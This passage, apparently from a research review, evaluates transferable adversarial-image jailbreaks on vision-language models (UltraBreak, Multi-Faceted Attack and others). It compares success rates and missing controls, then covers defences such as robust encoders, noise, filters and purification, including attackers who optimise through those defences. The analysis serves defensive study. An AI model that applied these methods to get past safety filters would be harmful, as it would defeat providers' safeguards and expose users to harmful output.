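| Model (AdvBench requests) | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request, unrestricted image | Full UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
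| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Mean of the four unseen models | 6.3% | 26.0% | 29.9% | 57.6% |

On LLaVA-v1.6, almost all of the gain comes from the new wording, and the image adds less than two points. On the other three models, the wording has little effect and the image adds 28 to 62 points. On average, the image adds about 32 points here and 31 on SafeBench.

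Cui and colleagues didn't test an unoptimised image, such as a blank one or random noise, with the same wording. The unrestricted image, an adversarial image that fits only the surrogate, is a partial substitute for that test. It raised the average by about 4 points on AdvBench, far less than the full attack did. But on SafeBench it raised GLM-4.1V's rate from 8% to 48%, compared with 66% for the full attack. Much of the gain on that model may therefore come from having any image in the prompt.

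They also didn't test the image with plainly worded requests. They tried three versions of part of the wording on GLM-4.1V, got rates between 66% and 72%, and concluded that the attack doesn't depend on the specific prompt. But all three versions kept the same general form, so the test can't show that the image would work without that form.

FigStep, which does not optimise pixels, averaged 67% on the unseen models with SafeBench, compared with 71% for UltraBreak. However, FigStep needs a new image for every request, while UltraBreak uses the same image for all of them.

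### UltraBreak on commercial models

Cui and colleagues removed the most harmful requests from their tests on commercial models, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers. The reported percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model.

| Commercial model | No attack | VAJM | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 22% | 38% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 12% | 6% | 42% |
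| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 16% | 20% |

The paper's main result on commercial models is that the average over the first three rose from 20% to 32%. If each model did receive 50 requests and the answers are independent, the 12-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 points. No single model's gain is clearly different from zero.

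The tests on commercial models lack a control that sends the reworded requests without the adversarial image. On SafeBench with the open models, the effect of rewording alone ranged from a 38-point drop in the success rate to a 28-point rise, so on a commercial model it could easily produce a 12-point gain or hide a larger effect of the image. VAJM's image lowered the rate on Gemini from 28% to 12%, which suggests that an ineffective adversarial image can make a model refuse more often. Sending the same text with an unoptimised image would help to separate these effects.

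UltraBreak had no visible benefit on the two larger models. The difference on GPT-5 was about one request, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often under attack than without it. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the size of the surrogate. In their tests with open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger target. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, and the companies' safety training and filters also differ from those of the open targets.

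The rates without an attack are high for models with strong safeguards. The worst requests had been removed, so many of the remaining ones may have been requests that a provider allows its model to answer.

### The image in Multi-Faceted Attack

Yang and colleagues' complete attack adds text that reframes the request and tries to get past content filters. Five people judged each answer by majority vote. Success rates on commercial models range from 20% on GPT-4.1 to 90% on Grok-2-Vision. They average 52.2%, slightly below the reported 52.8%. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which fits a set of 40 requests.

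The complete attack could have a high success rate even if its image contributes nothing. GPTFuzzer, an older text-only attack, scored 97.5% on Grok-2-Vision and 77.5% on Gemini 2.0 Pro, higher than the complete attack on both. GPTFuzzer failed entirely on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the new attack's advantage on those models could come from its text.

For commercial models, *Multi-Faceted Attack* also reports the better of two results, from two images at different resolutions, according to an appendix in the preprint. With 40 requests and a true success rate near 50%, choosing the better of two equally effective images would raise the reported rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

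Yang and colleagues tested the image alone on six open models. The last column below gives their results for Visual-AE, an older jailbreak image by Qi and colleagues.

| Open model | Vision encoder | No attack | New image alone | Visual-AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-ViT-G/14 | 32.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | CLIP ViT-G | 15.0% | 67.5% | 45.0% |
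| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.5% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| NVLM-D-72B | InternViT-6B | 5.0% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | custom | 10.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

The paper's average for the new image is 59.6%, compared with 17.5% without an attack. That average includes MiniGPT-4, and the team says it used that model's encoder to make the image. On the other five models, the rate rises from 14.5% to 53.5%.

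The 39-point gain may not show strong transfer, because there is no result for an unoptimised image. Hao and colleagues had found that a blank image alone made open models comply with many more requests. Visual-AE also averages 45.5% on the five models, although it dates from 2023 and belongs to the kind of attack that later studies found to transfer poorly. These 40 requests may be easy, or any strange image may raise the success rate on these models. Either would inflate the new image's result too.

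Visual-AE is the only attack in the paper that tests a jailbreak image on commercial models without the other components. Its success rate averages 12% across the nine models, with 0% on GPT-4V, 7.5% on GPT-4o and 25% on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Yang and colleagues don't report rates for these models without an attack, so the models might have complied just as often without the image.

They also write that an image made on LLaVA-1.6 succeeded 44.3% of the time on nine unseen models, some of them commercial. They cite their results for the complete attack, so this figure probably includes the effect of the text components.

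### The shared-encoder hypothesis

Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a "monoculture". If many VLMs use the same vision encoder, or encoders that represent pictures in similar ways, then an image that exploits one VLM should work on the others. They optimise their image until the vectors leaving the surrogate's connector resemble those of a written instruction, rather than targeting particular words in the answer. They hope that other models will respond to the image as they would to the instruction.

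The six open models partly fit this idea. Five of them use CLIP, EVA or InternViT encoders, and the image raised their attack success rates by 33 to 60 points. Llama-3.2 has a custom encoder, and its rate rose by only 7.5 points, or three requests out of 40. One of the attack's text components succeeded on Llama-3.2 57.5% of the time, so the small increase isn't simply because the model is better at refusing. But mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5 use the same type of encoder, and the image raised the rate by 60 points on one and 33 on the other, so something other than the encoder must explain that difference.

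It is also unclear which encoder produced the image. The main text names MiniGPT-4's encoder, but the preprint's appendix describes one image made on LLaVA-1.6 and another on InternVL-Chat-V1.5. LLaVA-1.6 uses a CLIP encoder, and InternVL-Chat-V1.5 uses an InternViT encoder, as NVLM does. If the team used those images in this test, some of the "unseen" models had nearly the same encoder as the surrogate.

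The hypothesis is hard to check for commercial models. According to the appendix, most of them have encoders derived from CLIP or from the vision transformer (ViT), but the companies haven't published enough detail to confirm this. ViT is also a general design, so two encoders that use it may have learned quite different representations.

Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between open VLMs even when both used the same encoder, so a shared encoder is not sufficient for transfer. They optimised their images on the complete surrogate, including its language model, so the images may have exploited features that another language model lacked. Optimising an image only on the encoder and connector avoids part of this problem. Yang and colleagues could test this hypothesis on the Prismatic models.

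### One image trained on three models

In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single image on three open VLMs at once and tested it on a fourth. They repeated this with each of the four models as the unseen one, first with one fixed target answer and then with a varied set. Their requests come from a different benchmark also called SafeBench.

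| Unseen model | No attack | Image with one target answer | Image with varied target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

The same images succeeded between 24% and 96% of the time on the models used in the optimisation, but had almost no effect on three of the four unseen models. The abstract's claim of transfer to unseen architectures therefore depends on the result for the fourth, LLaVA-1.5.

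LLaVA-1.5 is also the weakest of the four without an attack, and a simple text-only attack succeeded on it 45.3% of the time. Rahmatullaev and colleagues didn't test it with an ordinary image, so they can't tell how much of the 13-point gain depends on the optimised pixels.

This agrees with the earlier failure of images optimised on eight models at once. UltraBreak did better with one surrogate model, which suggests that restricting the image can help more than adding models.

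### How these results fit the earlier failures

UltraBreak's tests partly reproduce the result of Schaeffer and colleagues, who also used unrestricted images. On AdvBench, UltraBreak's unrestricted image worked on the surrogate but added little on unseen models. The two studies' conclusions differ only for images with a more constrained design, which Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test.

The letter-like patterns suggest why the restrictions might help. Gupta and colleagues argue that images fail to transfer because each connector translates them differently. Those differences should matter less for letters, since every capable VLM has to recognise letters to answer ordinary questions. A transferable jailbreak image might then work somewhat like a misdescription image, by showing something that many models recognise. Yang and colleagues' image, which imitates a written instruction, could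 work the same way. Neither team tested this explanation by comparing its image with one that shows the same kind of content in plain, legible writing.

The text sent with the image explains another part of the difference. On LLaVA-v1.6, UltraBreak's wording raised the success rate by 70 points without any image. A study that compared the full attack with plain requests would have counted that increase as successful image transfer.

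Differences in how the studies define success explain less. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged graded scores, while the newer studies count successes. But Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. UltraBreak raised the average from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. The wording alone hardly ever worked on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, so the image probably caused most of the increase on those two models.

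## Defences against transferred images

A defender can train the model to cope with adversarial images, or change each image before the model processes it. Training has produced large gains, but mostly in tests on one open model with 7 billion parameters. Changing the images takes fewer resources, and researchers have tried it on commercial models. In those tests, the strongest attack for making models misdescribe images kept more than two-thirds of its success under every filter. Most of these tests used images that the attacker hadn't optimised to survive the defence, so an attacker who knew about the defence would probably do better.

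### Adversarial training with an ordinary encoder

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ; x + δ, t, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε ]

θ denotes the trainable parameters, x the image, t the text, y the correct answer and L the loss for that answer. The inner step searches for the change δ that makes the correct answer least probable, and the outer step then adjusts θ to make that answer probable again.

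Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B. They trained with image alterations of up to 4/255, then attacked the trained models with full access to their weights. The weaker attack tries to steer the model away from one correct caption or answer. The stronger attack does this for several, then is repeated with more precise arithmetic on the images that the model still handles well. They scored answers by accuracy and captions by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The table shows averages over two captioning benchmarks and four question-answering benchmarks, with attacks at 8/255.

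| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: no attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Questions: no attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, adversarial training | 54.8 | 1.8 | under 1 | 36.6% | 5.9% | under 1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
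| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

When the model used an ordinary CLIP encoder, adversarial training nearly halved its caption score on unaltered pictures and made it more vulnerable to the weaker attack. Under the stronger attack, its score was already almost zero before the training. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of a VLM must start with a robust encoder.

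The CLIP encoder stayed fixed in this experiment, so only the connector and the language model could adapt. If a small alteration scrambles the encoder's vectors, these later parts have to learn the right answer from vectors that contain little information about the picture, which could damage what they had already learned. But the result doesn't show that training would fail if the CLIP encoder could adapt. The team reports letting the encoder adapt only for AdvXLCLIP-L, where doing so lowered the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

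### Starting from a robust encoder

FARE is a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on altered images. They kept its vectors close to the original ones so that it could replace CLIP in an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the vectors close limits how robust FARE can become. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP, but its developers trained it on altered images from a web-scale collection of captioned pictures. With AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA's caption score under the stronger attack was about three times its score with FARE, and its score on unaltered pictures fell by only 4 points.

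The team attributes this success more to the captions than to the scale of training. They cite a third encoder, trained adversarially on ImageNet's labelled photographs alone, which scored only 7.3 on captions under the stronger attack. That encoder is also smaller and saw far less data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training on captions from the effects of encoder size and amount of data.

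An earlier study, *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), used two larger encoders that had similar web-scale training, followed by further adversarial training on ImageNet. With the larger of the two, the caption score on the COCO benchmark under the stronger attack at 4/255 was 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE and 3.6 for CLIP. But on unaltered pictures from TextVQA, which tests the reading of text in images, accuracy was 24%, compared with 44% for CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained without the ImageNet stage, reached 39% in the 2026 tests, against 43% for CLIP, so that stage probably caused much of the loss.

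Robust encoders can be worse than standard ones at handling ordinary bad photographs. When Malik and colleagues increased the fog in COCO pictures from mild to severe, the caption score fell by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and by 14% with CLIP. When they did the same with reduced contrast, it fell by 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L and by 31% with CLIP. This matters for services whose users upload pictures taken in poor light or weather.

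A developer also can't combine CLIP's strengths with the robustness of another encoder by running the two together. The largest encoder from *Robust-LLaVA* averaged 43.5 over two captioning benchmarks and TextVQA under the weaker attack at 8/255. With CLIP added, the average fell to 8.0, close to the 6.7 of CLIP alone. The attacker only has to corrupt the vectors from the less robust encoder, since the language model uses both.

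### Images optimised on a different encoder

Those attacks were all white-box. Malik and colleagues also optimised images on LLaVA with one encoder and tested them on LLaVA with another. These are the COCO caption scores for alterations of up to 8/255. AdvXL-G is the largest encoder from *Robust-LLaVA*.

| Images optimised on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|
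| No alteration | 126.5 | 117.9 | 110.4 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 109.8 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 104.6 |
| LLaVA with AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 46.6 |

Images that ruined the CLIP version's captions barely affected the versions with robust encoders, even though all of them used the same language model. Since most attacks on commercial models rely on ordinary CLIP surrogates, a provider could gain considerable protection by switching to a robust encoder.

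An attacker could also switch to the robust encoders, because they are public. In tests by Malik and colleagues, images made on FARE cut the CLIP version's score by almost two-thirds, while images made on CLIP barely affected FARE. The attack therefore transferred well in only one direction, although they write that CLIP-based models transfer well to one another. Images made on AdvXL-G also affected FARE more than images made on CLIP did.

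In a second transfer test, they used SSA-CWA to optimise images on five ordinary vision models at once, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Across 100 pictures, LLaVA named the main object correctly 10 to 12 percentage points more often with AdvXLCLIP encoders than with the closest robust alternative. However, SSA-CWA is a weak test, since it rarely worked on commercial models when Li and colleagues tried it. Newer attacks that match crops or patches of a target picture would be a better test, especially if robust encoders were among the models used to optimise the images.

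In a white-box jailbreak test, the team paired adversarial images with about 1,200 prompts likely to draw toxic text, and counted the answers that a classifier marked as toxic. At 16/255 there were 573 with CLIP, 274 with FARE and 196 with the adversarially trained AdvXLCLIP-L version. They don't give counts for the same prompts with unaltered images, so some of the 196 may not be due to the attack. At 128/255 there were more toxic answers with FARE (626) than with CLIP (541), and 261 with the AdvXLCLIP-L version. A robust encoder therefore seems to help against jailbreak images as well, but the test did not cover transferred ones.

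### Random noise before the model sees the picture

Retraining a VLM is expensive, so Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture given to the ordinary CLIP version. The noise raised its scores under the stronger attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models, and lowered its scores on unaltered pictures only slightly.

They attribute this to the altered picture's unusual vectors. The encoder has learned in training to give similar vectors to slightly different versions of an ordinary photograph, so moderate noise hardly changes those vectors. An adversarial alteration depends on a precise pattern of pixels, which noise disrupts. Their measurements fit this account. As they added noise, the cosine similarity between the vectors of altered and unaltered pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71 with CLIP. With the robust model, the similarity started at about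 0.95 and changed little as noise was added.

An attacker who expects noise can optimise against many noisy copies at once, a method known as expectation over transformation:

maximise the average of L(θ; x + δ + z, t, y) over random draws of z, subject to |δ| ≤ ε

The alteration δ then has to work whatever noise z the defender adds. Malik and colleagues write that their defence still helped a great deal against such an attack, but that this result doesn't extend to an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. In their appendix, a caption describes the attackers in the noise results as unaware of the defence, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

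*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests randomised smoothing, which combines results from several noisy copies of a picture, against attacks that change how confident a VLM appears rather than what it describes. Smoothing seemed to stop images made without the defence in mind, but it failed in every case tested when the attacker optimised through the noise.

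Changing the text is a weaker defence. Malik and colleagues tried warning the model that the picture might be adversarial, and tried putting a random sentence before the question. Neither helped the ordinary CLIP version much against the stronger attack.

### Filters on commercial models

Jia and colleagues put six filters in front of six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and sent 100 altered pictures to each model. These are the average success rates, with a similarity threshold of 0.5:

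| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 16 levels per colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice, had little effect on any of the attacks. Reducing each colour to 16 levels also had fairly little effect. Those levels are about 17 steps apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so a change of 16 can still push a colour value to the next level. Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the picture with fewer abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

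The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It worked about as well as ComDefend and DISCO, which use trained networks to rebuild a cleaner image. Under DISCO, IAU-FOA still kept 69% of its original success, and M-Attack-V2 kept 47%.

Jia and colleagues don't report how the filters affect descriptions of unaltered pictures, which a provider would need to know before choosing between these filters. Their pictures are only 224 pixels wide, so a 3 × 3 filter blurs them much more than it would a large photograph.

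*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) found a similar order when it tested its attack, VISTA, on 50 images. Under three strengths of JPEG compression, VISTA succeeded 90% to 96% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Noise lowered the rate to 68% on both models, and a median filter lowered it to 78% on GPT-4o and 64% on GPT-5. With so few images, a measured rate of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 79%, so the test can't show whether noise or median filtering is the better defence.

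### Purification with a generative model

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The defender first buries the alteration in noise:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · z

Here x is the incoming picture, z is random noise, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. A higher t erases more of the alteration but also more of the original picture, and the model fills the gaps with generated detail.

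Purification works well against M-Attack on open models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which introduced PRAF-Attack, reports that purification cut M-Attack's average success rate on four models from 60.7% to 13.8%. Newer attacks had higher success rates after purification, at 37.9% for MPCAttack and 42.7% for PRAF-Attack. The supplement to *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* gives similar rates under DiffPure, 15.1% for M-Attack and 38.5% for MPCAttack. If the supplement used the same four open models as the paper's other tests, the two attacks' rates without a defence were about 44% and 63%.

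Purification that blocks the attacker's chosen description doesn't always restore the correct one. When any wrong description counted as a success, M-Attack still succeeded 48% of the time after purification and MPCAttack 78%. Some of these errors may come from the purification itself. Purifying unaltered images and counting the wrong descriptions would test this, but the supplement doesn't include that control.

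There is less evidence on closed models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested its attack on six open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The success rate across the eight models averages 42.0% with no defence (the paper gives 43.25%), 29.4% with JPEG compression and 25.8% with DiffPure. Most of the fall came from the open models. The attack was already weak on the closed models, and DiffPure lowered its success rate only from 16.6% to 12.6% on GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 10.4% on Gemini. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 remained the most effective of the attacks they compared, even when purification added so much noise that it came close to generating a new image.

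### Attacks that anticipate the filter

Jia and colleagues applied their filters to finished images that the attacker had not optimised to survive filtering. An attacker who expected a median filter or added noise could include it in the optimisation on surrogate models, without the provider's weights. The attack success rates under each filter are therefore better read as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

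M-Attack's random crops and IAU-FOA's tinted copies are a partial form of this preparation, which may help explain why mild filters have so little effect. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) goes further by steering the alteration away from the fine detail that compression and smoothing remove. On three closed models, its attack beat M-Attack-V2 by 9 to 16 percentage points under JPEG compression and under cropping.

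Even with no added filter, the success rates on commercial services reflect any resizing, compression or filtering that the provider already applies to uploads. The experiments don't identify those steps, so their effect is unknown. The small size of the test pictures adds to the uncertainty, because a service that shrinks large uploads might leave a picture 224 pixels wide unchanged but blur the alteration in a full-size photograph.
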